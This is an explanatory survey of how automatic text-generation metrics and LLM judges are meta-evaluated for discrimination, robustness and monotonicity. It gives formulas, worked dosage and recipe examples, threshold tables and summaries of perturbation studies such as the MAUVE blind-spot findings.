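# Meta-evaluation of text-generation metrics: discrimination, robustness and monotonicity

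## What a text-generation metric is and the three properties it should have

A text-generation metric is a procedure for scoring computer-generated text, such as a translation, a summary or an answer to a question. Researchers and developers rely on metrics because having people rate every output takes too long and costs too much. Meta-evaluation tests the metric itself by running it on texts whose quality is already known and checking whether the scores are right. Much of this testing concerns three properties. A metric has discrimination if it scores a text with a real error clearly below one without it. It has robustness if its score holds steady when the text changes in ways that don't matter, and monotonicity if its score keeps falling as errors become more numerous or more serious.

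### Why programs do the scoring

The best evidence that one system writes better than another would come from several people rating many outputs of both. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) explains that this rarely happens in day-to-day work because rating takes skilled people and detailed guidelines, and a team that waited a few days for results after every small change to a model would make little progress. (NLG stands for natural language generation, or producing text by computer.)

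Automatic metrics score text almost instantly. Researchers cite the scores as evidence that a new system beats older ones, and developers use them to choose among candidate models. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) tested its metric on model selection by mixing the outputs of real translation systems to create 10,000 artificial ones. Each trial drew 100 of these at random and recorded whether the system with the highest metric score was also the one human raters put first. The draw was repeated 100,000 times. Some developers also train models to raise a metric's score, which can pass the metric's faults on to the model. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about radiology reports, where a metric that leaves out what clinicians value can steer a model towards unsafe text.

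Much of the field now depends on these scores. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. The share that used a large language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with any human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period.

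### Four families of metric

Many metrics compare the output with a reference, which is a text taken as correct and usually written by a person. Other metrics need no reference and compare the output with the source document or with the instruction that produced it. References are convenient but limited, because a sentence usually has many good translations and the test set contains only one or a few of them.

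The oldest family of metrics counts word overlap. BLEU, which dates from 2002, calculates the share of the output's n-grams (runs of consecutive words) that also occur in the reference, separately for runs of one, two, three and four words. It then averages the four shares and lowers the result for very short outputs. *ROUGE* (2004) describes similar measures for summaries, which count the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs that a generated summary shares with summaries written by people. Both metrics are still widely used, and 87% of the machine translation papers sampled by Yang and colleagues report BLEU.

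Embedding metrics compare meanings instead of requiring exact matches. BERTScore uses a language model to turn every word piece in the output and the reference into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in context. It then matches each piece in one text with the most similar piece in the other and averages the similarities. "Imported" can therefore count as a near match for "foreign", whereas BLEU would give it no credit.

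Another group of metrics consists of models that learn to score from examples. COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues built for translation (*COMET*, 2020), takes in the source sentence, the translation and a reference, and is trained to predict human judgements. One of the human scores used in training starts at 100 and subtracts points for errors relative to sentence length, with a weight of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. AlignScore was trained on data sets for seven language tasks, including entailment (whether one text follows from another), question answering, fact verification and paraphrase. As *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes, it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), checks each sentence of the output against every chunk, keeps the best match for each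 sentence and averages over the sentences. Because of this averaging, one completely unsupported sentence in a ten-sentence summary can lower the score by at most a tenth.

The newest family is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade a text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main variants. The model either scores a single answer or picks the better of two, and in both cases the prompt may include a correct solution. GPT-4, the strongest judge tested, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

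The boundaries between the families are loose. BARTScore scores a text by the probability that a pretrained language model assigns to it. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) groups it with the LLM judges, while *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) groups it with BLEU among the rule-based heuristics.

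### Validation by human correlation

The usual way to show that a metric works is to have people rate a set of outputs, score the same outputs with the metric and compute the correlation between the ratings and the scores. Zhang and colleagues write, "Better metrics have a higher correlation with human judgments." Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the ratings and scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's measure only how well they agree on the order of the outputs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

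The correlation depends heavily on whether each point is a whole translation system, with its scores averaged over a test set, or a single sentence. For English-to-German translation in 2018 data, Zhang and colleagues report system-level Pearson correlations of 0.981 for BLEU and 0.989 for BERTScore. On single sentences from the following year's data, Rei and colleagues report Kendall correlations of 0.248 for BLEU, 0.363 for BERTScore and 0.427 for their best version of COMET. Kendall's coefficient is usually lower than Pearson's on the same data, but not by nearly enough to explain this gap, which arises because averaging hides many misjudged sentences. LLM judges show a similar gap. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of open-ended questions about local knowledge, their correlation with human judgments was above 0.95 in most conditions for ranking systems and roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for judging single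 answers.

Correlations also vary with the data. Oliva and colleagues collected the original validation of each well-known metric and found that these used different tasks, data sets and coefficients, so their results can't be compared directly. On one set of news summaries, the version of ROUGE that counts single words did worst and the version that counts four-word runs did best, but on another data set the single-word version did best. Changing the reference summaries can also change the correlation. When researchers replaced those in a news data set with new ones by freelance writers, one variant of ROUGE correlated better with human ratings of faithfulness.

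Even a high and stable correlation can hide serious errors, because one coefficient pools every kind of error. Suppose people rate a hundred translations and the ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100. A metric reproduces 98 of the ratings exactly, but gives 90 to two translations that people rated 0 because a single wrong word reverses the meaning. Its Pearson correlation is still about 0.91. Another metric could catch both of those errors, be slightly off everywhere else, and have the same correlation. The coefficient doesn't distinguish the two metrics, though the difference would matter to a hospital or a law firm. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project for 1,600 languages, found a similar problem in practice, where automatic metrics agreed with people in most cases but scored a sentence far too high when the only mistake was in its key word. LLM judges show a related pattern in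 the papers that Yang and colleagues examined by hand, with moderately high correlations with people on overall quality but median correlations near or below 0.4 on fluency and coherence.

### Discrimination, robustness and monotonicity

A more direct test is to introduce errors on purpose. A perturbation is a deliberate, controlled edit to a text, made to see how the score changes. If the edit changes only one thing, the original and edited texts form a minimal pair, such as a radiology report that describes a 3 cm mass and the same report with 9 cm. Any difference between the two scores must come from that edit. The drawback is that the errors are somewhat artificial. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites earlier work in which error detection carried over poorly from artificial mistakes to real ones.

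Discrimination is the simplest property to test with perturbations. In an example from Sai and colleagues, the reference translation of a French sentence calls the grapefruit "my most loved fruit". One candidate says "my most expensive fruit" and otherwise copies the reference word for word. Another is a freer but correct translation, with "favorite" for "most loved". Counting matching words favors the wrong translation, which shares 13 of its 14 words and 11 of its 13 two-word runs with the reference, compared with 9 of 11 words and 6 of 10 runs for the correct one. A metric with good discrimination would score the wrong translation clearly lower, as a reader would.

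A metric lacks robustness when it makes the opposite mistake and penalizes a text that has nothing wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues give an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same thing, and "people like visiting places abroad" does not. BLEU scores the second candidate higher because it shares two words with the reference instead of one, so a developer who trusted BLEU would reject a good paraphrase.

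Discrimination and robustness are each of little use alone. A metric that gave every text the same score would be perfectly robust but could not tell good texts from bad ones. A metric that gave full marks to exact copies of the reference and zero to everything else would catch every real error, but it would also penalize every harmless rewording. It would fail monotonicity too, because minor and severe errors would both score zero.

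Testing monotonicity requires at least three texts in order of severity, where severity means how much an error matters to the reader's purpose. Suppose a recipe note reads "The soup contains no nuts and serves four." A version with a small error says that the soup contains no nuts and feeds five, while a version with a dangerous error says that it contains many nuts and serves four. By the share of words that match the original, the correct text scores 8 out of 8, the small error 6 out of 8 and the dangerous error 7 out of 8. Both faulty versions score below the correct one, so this metric passes a simple test of discrimination. It fails on monotonicity because the dangerous error scores higher than the small one, which happened to change more words. The weights in the human score that Rei and colleagues used avoid this problem by counting a critical error as much as ten minor ones, however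 few words it touches.

Score direction often confuses readers who compare studies. A quality score, the common form and the one Lan and colleagues describe, is higher for better text, so it should fall as severity rises. A penalty or distance is lower for better text, so it should rise with severity. Edit distance, for instance, counts the changes needed to turn the output into the reference, so a perfect copy gets zero. Subtracting a quality score from its maximum turns it into a penalty, so the requirement is the same for both forms except for the sign.

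### Where the three ideas come from

Li and colleagues used the names discrimination, robustness and monotonicity together in their 2025 work on radiology reports, but researchers had sought each property for years. Sai and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a good metric must detect when a few changed words completely change a sentence's meaning, and must also tolerate harmless substitutions. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues had already tested BERTScore on sentence pairs designed to fool a paraphrase detector.

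*Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) used perturbations to argue that a high correlation with human judgements is not enough to establish a metric's reliability. In one experiment, the researchers replaced every output in a test set with a single sentence from the training data, and several metrics gave unexpectedly high scores.

*Measuring the Measuring Tools* (2022) gives an earlier formal treatment of monotonicity, for metrics that measure the distance between whole collections of text. It uses collections prepared at graded levels of separation and checks with Spearman's coefficient that the measured distance rises with the level.

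## How each property is turned into a number

One dosage instruction is enough to try out most of the measures. The reference is "The patient should take 5 mg twice a day after meals", which has 11 words. The metric is word-overlap F1, which combines the share of the output's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the output:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matching words}}{\text{words in output} + \text{words in reference}}$$

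An exact copy of the reference scores 1. Changing "5" to "50" leaves 10 matching words, so the score is 20/22, or 0.91. Also changing "day" to "week" lowers it to 0.82, and then changing "after" to "before" lowers it to 0.73. A pharmacist might also write "Take 5 mg two times daily following food", which is the same instruction in 8 words. Only "take", "5" and "mg" match, so it scores 6/19, or 0.32.

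The score falls with each added error, as it should. But the harmless rewording gets the lowest score, far below a text that states ten times the correct dose.

### Discrimination

Write $m(x)$ for the score of a text $x$. Suppose a test set has $N$ minimal pairs, each with a clean text $x_i$ and a copy $x_i^-$ that contains a real error. The simplest measure is the share of pairs in which the clean text scores higher:

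$$\text{paired accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[m(x_i) > m(x_i^-)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) applies this test to translation metrics, using 35 kinds of perturbation. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool for building metrics from a small amount of human feedback, calls the same quantity sensitivity. On the dosage text, word-overlap F1 gets all three pairs right.

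Paired accuracy ignores the size of the gap. The average margin measures it:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(m(x_i) - m(x_i^-)\right)$$

The three dosage margins are 0.09, 0.18 and 0.27, which average 0.18. Whether 0.18 is large depends on how widely the metric's scores spread in practice. *SVGFaith* (2026), a test of metrics for drawings generated from text, shows the effect of spread by treating any score gap below a chosen tolerance as a tie and then raising the tolerance. PickScore, a metric whose scores all lie within a few hundredths of one another, tied on 68% of pairs in one test at a tolerance of 0.01, and on every pair at 0.05, where its accuracy was zero. A five-point LLM judge, whose rescaled scores move in steps of 0.2, kept the same accuracy throughout. PickScore's accuracy fell only because the score gaps behind its correct preferences were smaller than the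 tolerance and so counted as ties.

Coarse scales also cause ties, because a judge that grades from 1 to 5 will often give both texts the same grade. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) describes ties as a key difficulty when researchers compare single translations, but a minor one when they compare whole systems, whose average scores are rarely equal. The formula for paired accuracy above counts a tie as a failure. Other versions give a tie half credit, so two studies can report different accuracies for the same scores.

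Both measures compare a text with its own twin, but a hospital that screens generated reports has no twin to look at. It needs good texts to score above bad ones even when they are about different patients. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, tests this by comparing every good text with every bad one:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{x \in P}\sum_{y \in Q}\left(\mathbf{1}[m(x) > m(y)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[m(x) = m(y)]\right)$$

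Here $P$ is the set of $n_+$ good texts and $Q$ is the set of $n_-$ bad ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes the AUC as the probability that a randomly drawn member of one group scores higher than a randomly drawn member of the other, with ties broken by a coin flip, so 0.5 is chance. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the AUC for sentences that are labelled but not paired, because accuracy would require a cut-off and a sensible one is hard to find for such scores.

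Paired accuracy can be perfect while the AUC is mediocre. Suppose three clean texts score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, and their faulty versions score 0.85, 0.65 and 0.45. Each clean text scores higher than its own faulty version. But because the topic of the text affects the score more than the error does, only 6 of the 9 possible clean-faulty comparisons are correct, which gives an AUC of 0.67.

Accuracy at a threshold is the most practical measure. The discrimination accuracy $D_\theta$ is the share of texts with a real error that score below a cut-off $\theta$ and are therefore rejected.

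### Robustness

Each clean text now has a harmless rewrite $\tilde{x}_i$, and the question is how far the score moves. The size of the move means little until it is set against the metric's usable range, from the score $L$ of a worthless text to the score $U$ of an ideal one:

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\left|m(x_i) - m(\tilde{x}_i)\right|}{U - L}$$

Ryan and colleagues apply this formula to scores they have already normalised. It takes the absolute value because some rewrites raise the score and others lower it, and these changes would cancel in a plain average. For the dosage rewrite, with a range from 0 to 1, stability is 0.32. The harmless rewording lowers the score two and a half times as much as three errors together.

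Many metrics have no natural endpoints, so researchers measure an upper and a lower bound. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020), which sets out five conditions for metrics of factual accuracy in summaries, uses the score of the reference summary as the upper bound and the score of a random summary from the same collection as the lower one. On one-sentence news summaries, BERTScore had only 3.7 points between its bounds (80.1 to 83.8 on a 100-point scale), while FEQA, which uses questions and answers drawn from the summary, had 26.7 (1.2 to 27.9). A single planted error in a name or other entity lowered BERTScore by 0.23 points and FEQA by 4.67. FEQA's drop was twenty times as large in raw points, but less than three times as large as a share of the range (about 17% against 6%). Karpinska and colleagues likewise score an empty text and an unrelated one as lower bounds, and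 use the empty text to express each drop as a ratio.

Robustness also has a threshold version. $R_\theta$ is the share of harmless rewrites that score at or above the cut-off, and so pass.

### Monotonicity

Number the versions of each text by severity, $s = 0, 1, \dots, K$, where level 0 is the clean text. The usual summary is a correlation between level and score. For a quality metric the ideal value is −1, and for a penalty it is +1. Pearson's coefficient is

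$$r = \frac{\sum (s - \bar{s})(m - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum (s - \bar{s})^2 \sum (m - \bar{m})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw values. Kendall's looks at pairs of texts. If $A$ pairs move in the same direction on severity and score, and $B$ pairs move in opposite directions, then

$$\tau_b = \frac{A - B}{\sqrt{(A + B + T_s)(A + B + T_m)}}$$

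where $T_s$ counts the pairs that tie only on severity and $T_m$ those that tie only on score.

The dosage scores of 1, 0.91, 0.82 and 0.73 lie on a straight line, so the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients all equal −1. Scores of 1.00, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20 also fall at every step, so Spearman and Kendall are still −1, but Pearson is −0.81 because the drops are so uneven. Monotonicity only requires the score to fall at each step, so the rank coefficients match the definition more closely.

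Closest of all is the share of items that the metric orders correctly at every step:

$$\text{full-order share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[m(x_i^0) > m(x_i^1) > \dots > m(x_i^K)\right]$$

The dosage text passes this strict test. Random scores would put four versions in the right order only once in 24 tries on average, and five versions once in 120.

The metric passes only by counting changed words, though, since each planted error changes one word. Replacing "after" with the synonym "following" would lower the score by the same 0.09 as multiplying the dose by ten. The number of errors also rises at each step, but the danger may not. A dose of 50 mg twice a day adds up to 700 mg a week, whereas 50 mg twice a week is 100 mg, much closer to the correct 70 mg. A monotonicity result is therefore meaningful only if the ordering chosen for the test is sound.

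With more than one item, the result also depends on how the scores are grouped. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares four groupings for correlations with human ratings, and the same options apply to severity levels. One can pool all the texts and compute a single coefficient, compute one coefficient per source text and average them, do the same per system, or average each system's scores before correlating. Combining these with three coefficients gives twelve measures, and no two of them ranked the 32 metrics in the same way on a well-known set of summaries. Pearson on pooled texts was best at telling metrics apart and gave the most stable rankings. In severity tests, however, pooling mixes differences between topics with differences between levels.

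### Choosing the cut-off

A higher cut-off $\theta$ raises $D_\theta$ but lowers $R_\theta$, because it rejects more faulty texts and more harmless rewrites. Suppose five texts with serious errors score 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85, and five harmless rewrites score 0.50, 0.72, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90.

| Cut-off θ | Errors rejected, D | Rewrites accepted, R | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
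| 0.62 | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.71 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.88 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, needed one cut-off per metric so that they could compare ordinary scores with LLM judges that output verdicts. They tried every threshold and kept the one that maximises the worse of the two accuracies:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \min(D_\theta, R_\theta)$$

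This value is 0.71 in the table. The rule prevents a metric from scoring well when it is accurate on only one side. A metric that rejects everything has an average accuracy of 50%, but its accuracy on the worse side, the texts it should accept, is 0%.

Fifty percent is also the benchmark for the maximin value. If faulty texts and harmless rewrites had the same distribution of scores, any cut-off that caught 70% of the errors would also reject 70% of the rewrites. $D$ and $R$ would therefore always add up to 100%, and the best compromise would be 50% on each. A lower value means that faulty texts tend to score higher than harmless rewrites, as in the dosage example and in Lu and colleagues' radiology test, where BLEU reached 19% on both $D$ and $R$.

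The table also shows separately two things that a single accuracy figure combines, which are whether the metric can tell the groups apart and whether the cut-off is in a sensible place. The AUC measures the first without any cut-off, and here it is 0.72 because the harmless text scores higher in 18 of the 25 comparisons. Someone who used a cut-off of 0.50 because it is halfway up the scale would catch one error in five and conclude that the metric can't detect errors. If every score were halved, the same cut-off would reject all ten texts. The metric would still separate the groups equally well, and a cut-off of 0.355 would restore the 80% on both sides. A bad cut-off is easy to fix, but no cut-off can fully separate groups whose scores overlap.

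When an LLM judge returns labels, the model and the prompt determine the cut-off. Lu and colleagues count a report as significantly wrong if the judge lists at least one critical or significant error, so a strict judge behaves like a metric with a high threshold. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that a judge's strictness matters when people use its scores as absolute grades, but could not show that it matters for ranking the judges against one another.

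Choosing the maximin threshold on the test data itself favors the metric. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) treats a related measure, the best F1 over all thresholds, as an upper bound on what a threshold fixed in advance could achieve. In the example, 0.71 works because it falls in the narrow gap between 0.70 and 0.72, and the next ten texts may not have a gap there. The maximin rule also weighs a missed error and a false alarm equally. A hospital might insist on catching every error and accept the last row of the table, where four out of five harmless rewrites go back for review.

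### What averages and short scales hide

Researchers often average the scores at each severity level and check whether the averages fall. The averages can fall neatly when no single item does:

| Item | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Every item has one step in the wrong direction, so the share of items in full order is zero. The average score still falls at each level, and its Pearson correlation with severity is −0.99.

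A correlation of that size is unremarkable when it is computed from only three points. Gabriel and colleagues planted one, two or three errors and correlated the number of errors with the average score. For one metric, a coefficient of −0.99 had a p-value of 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Three unrelated numbers are in strictly decreasing order one time in six, and four are one time in 24. A longer scale helps only if each point is reliable. Li and colleagues used five severity groups for radiology reports, but each point on their curves averages only four pairs of reports.

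With only a few severity levels, a strong correlation can also hide a reversal. Scores of 1.00, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.45 have a Pearson correlation of −0.92 with severity, even though the worst text scores higher than the one before it. An exact-match metric, which gives 1 to the clean text and 0 to all three faulty ones, has a Spearman coefficient of −0.77 despite scoring one error the same as three.

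Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, show both effects on real data. They sorted answers to exam-style questions into eight classes, from an exact match down to a contradiction, which gives 25 pairs of classes with a strict order. A metric violates that order when its average score for the better class is not higher than its average for the worse one. Their own metric, CAP, had 4 violations, COMET had 9 and BLEU had 14. CAP also ranked 78% of individual answer pairs correctly, but much of that figure comes from easy contrasts, such as an exact answer against a wrong one. It scored a complete answer with some true extra detail higher than an answer that left something out only 16% of the time. This is because CAP puts 85% of the weight on whether the reference answer implies the candidate, and the reference implies a partial answer but not the extra detail.

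Raw averages also depend on the metric's scale. Li and colleagues define their discriminative score as a metric's average score on reports with serious errors, where lower is better, and their robustness score as its average on reports with harmless changes, where higher is better. Replacing each word-overlap F1 score $m$ with $0.8 + 0.2m$ compresses the scores into the top fifth of the scale without changing how the texts rank. The dosage rewrite's score rises from 0.32 to 0.86, which makes the metric seem robust, and the scores of the three faulty versions rise to between 0.95 and 0.98, which makes it seem unable to discriminate.

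Paired accuracy, AUC, Spearman, Kendall and the full-order share depend only on the order of the scores, so this compression does not change them. The maximin accuracies do not change either, because the best cut-off moves with the scores. Pearson's coefficient stays the same if every score is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it, but it can change under a nonlinear transformation, such as squaring every score. Dividing the stability measure by the usable range likewise corrects for linear changes but not for nonlinear ones. A related problem is that a few extreme scores can distort an average. This is partly why Lu and colleagues replaced Li and colleagues' averages with classification at a threshold, where each score can change only one verdict.

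### Why no property implies the others

A metric can do well on one property and badly on another, as a few artificial metrics show. The AUC in the table compares faulty texts with acceptable ones, half of which are exact copies of the reference and half harmless rewrites.

| Metric | Paired accuracy | Stability | Full-order share | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every text | 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 |
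| 1 for an exact copy, 0 otherwise | 100% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.75 |
| Word-overlap F1, dosage text | 100% | 0.32 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1 if there is no real error, 0 otherwise | 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Topic-based score, minus 0.001 per real error | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | just above 0.50 |

The first two rows give the values for the constant metric and the exact-match metric described earlier. The constant metric's correlation with severity is undefined, because Pearson's formula divides by zero when the scores never vary. The metric in the fourth row detects errors perfectly but scores a misspelled drug name and a fatal dose the same if both count as real errors, so it discriminates without being monotonic. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found a milder form of this problem in practice. Both LLM evaluators and trained experts often located a major translation error but underrated its severity. The study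 concludes that finding errors and grading them are partly independent abilities.

The last row needs more care. If level 0 is the clean text, full monotonicity does guarantee perfect paired accuracy on the same items, because the score falls at every step from the clean text. It doesn't guarantee anything about the size of the gap or about comparisons between items. For example, a metric that gives clean weather reports 0.9 and clean legal summaries 0.4, then subtracts 0.001 per error, is monotonic and robust. But it is useless for deciding which texts to reject, and rounding its scores to two decimals removes most of the information about errors.

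### Reliability and validity

Educational testing has dealt with similar problems for more than a century, and Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, apply its methods to text metrics. Classical test theory splits an observed score $X$ into a true score $T$ and a random error $E$ that averages out to zero. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences:

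$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

$T$ can't be observed, so researchers estimate reliability indirectly, for example by running the metric twice on the same outputs and correlating the results. The estimate helps show whether one score is clearly below another. Suppose a metric's scores vary across systems with a standard deviation of 0.05 and its reliability is 0.8. The random error then has a standard deviation of about 0.022 in each score and about 0.032 in the difference between two scores, so a gap of 0.03 between two systems is no larger than the noise.

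Repeating the run says nothing about robustness. Word-overlap F1 gives the dosage rewrite exactly 0.32 every time, so its test-retest reliability is perfect. Robustness turns into a question of reliability only if the tester treats different wordings of the same content as repeat measurements, and the spread among their scores as error. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, do something close to this with the judge's instructions. They add typos, line breaks and synonyms to the prompt, and then fit a statistical model that estimates the underlying quality of each text. Their reliability measure is

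$$\rho = \frac{V}{V + W}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the quality estimates across texts and $W$ is the average uncertainty of a single estimate, also expressed as a variance. A value of 0.7, their minimum for an acceptable judge, means that 70% of the variation reflects real differences in quality. They compare judges on estimated quality and not on raw ratings because judges use the scale differently. One may use all five grades while another never goes below 3.

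Validity concerns systematic error, or whether the score tracks what it is meant to measure. Discrimination and monotonicity belong here because both concern whether the score changes when quality does. Robustness could go under either heading. Ryan and colleagues put both their sensitivity and stability measures under construct validity, arguing that a good measure should respond to what it targets and to nothing else.

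Correlation with human ratings is also a test of validity, but reliability limits it. Xiao and colleagues point out that the correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If human ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and a metric has 0.9, their correlation can't exceed about 0.73. Tests with planted errors avoid that ceiling because the answer key comes from the edit rather than from noisy ratings. Their weakness is that people still have to decide which edits are harmful and which are harmless.

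## Experiments that plant one error and watch the score

To build a minimal pair, a tester takes an output that a person wrote or approved, such as the translation "The clinic closes at six on Fridays", and changes one thing in it, for instance "six" to "nine". The metric scores both versions against the same reference and source document, and the damaged version should score lower. If it doesn't, the metric has failed to penalize that error in that sentence.

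The choice of clean text affects how hard the test is. If the clean text is the reference itself, the metric starts from a perfect match and almost any edit lowers the score, so even BLEU does well. A more realistic design uses two independent human texts, one as the reference and the other as the output to damage. This is harder because the two texts already have many harmless differences in wording before the error is added.

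Researchers also differ on how far the score must fall for a metric to pass. Some accept any drop, while others require the score to fall about as much as a person would lower it.

### Comparing the metric's drop with a person's

In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) wrote 34 perturbation templates, which are rules such as "negate the sentence" or "drop the question word", and ran 25 metrics on the edited texts. Most templates target one criterion by which people rate text, such as fluency or coverage of the source data, and a few make harmless changes as a control. The templates cover 18 criteria in six tasks: translation, summarization, dialogue, question generation, image captioning and the description of structured data.

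Fifteen computer science graduates with a background in language processing supplied the human side. For each template they gave a penalty from 0 (no difference) to 10 (a drastic change). On the project's web page, Sai and colleagues explain that the raters had to say how much they would lower their score on seeing such an anomaly. When the team split the raters into random halves, the two halves' average penalties had a Kendall correlation of 0.79. The measure for each metric and template is

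$$s = \left(h(\hat{p}) - h(p)\right) - \left(f(\hat{p}) - f(p)\right)$$

where $p$ is the original text, $\hat{p}$ the edited one, $h$ the human score and $f$ the metric's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose people would take off 0.9 for a negation and the metric's score falls only from 0.95 to 0.90. Then $s = -0.9 + 0.05 = -0.85$, and the negative sign means that the metric reacts too little. A positive value means that it reacts too much.

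In translation, BERTScore, BLEURT (a learned metric fine-tuned on human ratings) and MoverScore (another embedding metric) lowered their scores far less than people would when an edit added a negation, substituted an antonym, or changed a name or number. These three were among the metrics that correlated best with human ratings in the same study. In dialogue, no metric penalized generic replies such as "thanks" or "I'm sorry, can you repeat?", which the raters penalized heavily. Most question-generation metrics missed a dropped question word, which turns "When was he born?" into "Was he born?". For summaries, most metrics missed reordered sentences, repeated phrases and pronouns that replaced the nouns a reader needed. For descriptions of structured data, most missed deleted names and irrelevant added text. ViLBERTScore, then a leading metric for image captions, missed changes in people's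 gender and in the attributes of objects.

The metrics had different weaknesses, though. BLEURT and MoverScore came close to the human penalty for jumbled word order, and BERTScore did not.

The human penalties are coarse because the raters gave one per template, not one per edited text, so reversing the main point of a sentence counts the same as reversing a minor aside. The formula also depends on the metric's scale. BERTScore's usable range on short news summaries is 3.7 points out of 100. A metric with that range would fall 0.86 short of a human penalty of 0.9 even if it scored the negated sentence as low as a random text. Unless the normalization stretches such a narrow range, the formula makes metrics whose scores lie close together look less sensitive to errors than they are.

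A narrow scale does not explain the negation result, however. In *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022) negated sentences in news articles and scored the results against the originals. The average score was 0.65 for NUBIA, a learned metric, 0.77 for BLEURT, and between 0.81 and 0.86 for the others, including BERTScore and BLEU. BERTScore fell nearly to zero when the researchers deleted almost every word, so it had room to fall further for a negation. All of these metrics would pass the lenient rule, since the originals served as references. Koch and colleagues collected no human ratings, so they could not determine how far the scores should fall. Their negation software, which its makers label experimental, may also have negated only part of some long sentences.

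### Damaging a whole set of human texts

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, applied the lenient rule to sets of texts. For translation they used 1,000 German sentences, each with two human translations into English. One served as the reference and the other as the "gold" output, a stand-in for an excellent system's output. They damaged every gold text in the same way and left the sources and references unchanged. A metric fails if the damaged set does not score lower than the gold set. They built similar tests for news summaries and for open-ended text, where the gold set was paragraphs from Wikipedia.

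The clearest result from He et al. concerns MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. MAUVE represents each text by features, a list of numbers from inside a language model, and compares the two sets of features. The researchers took paragraphs of about 256 tokens and, in each, either replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones or shuffled them. The table shows how much the score changed.

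| Damage to ten tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 features | MAUVE with RoBERTa features |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens at the start | −1.3% | −96.1% |
| Random tokens in the middle | −6.5% | −89.7% |
| Random tokens at the end | −99.4% | −96.3% |
| Shuffled tokens at the start | −4.7% | −64.7% |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | −1.8% | −37.8% |
| Shuffled tokens at the end | −97.9% | −75.0% |

MAUVE's default model was GPT-2, a language model from 2019. MAUVE has a blind spot for errors at the start of a paragraph because it takes its features only from the model's representation of the last token, which has to carry information about everything before it. Plots of GPT-2's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to another, confirmed that each token's representation draws mostly on the tokens just before it, so little information about the start of the paragraph reaches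 the end. RoBERTa's attention extends across the whole text, and when it replaces GPT-2, errors at the start lower the score as much as errors at the end. The two models differ in other ways too, but the attention plots and the effect of swapping the model both support this explanation.

The lenient rule would have missed this flaw. With random tokens at the start, MAUVE's score fell from 0.961 to 0.949, which counts as a pass. The flaw shows only when the same damage moves to another position. The 99.4% drop is also out of proportion, since the damage covered about 4% of the text in every case.

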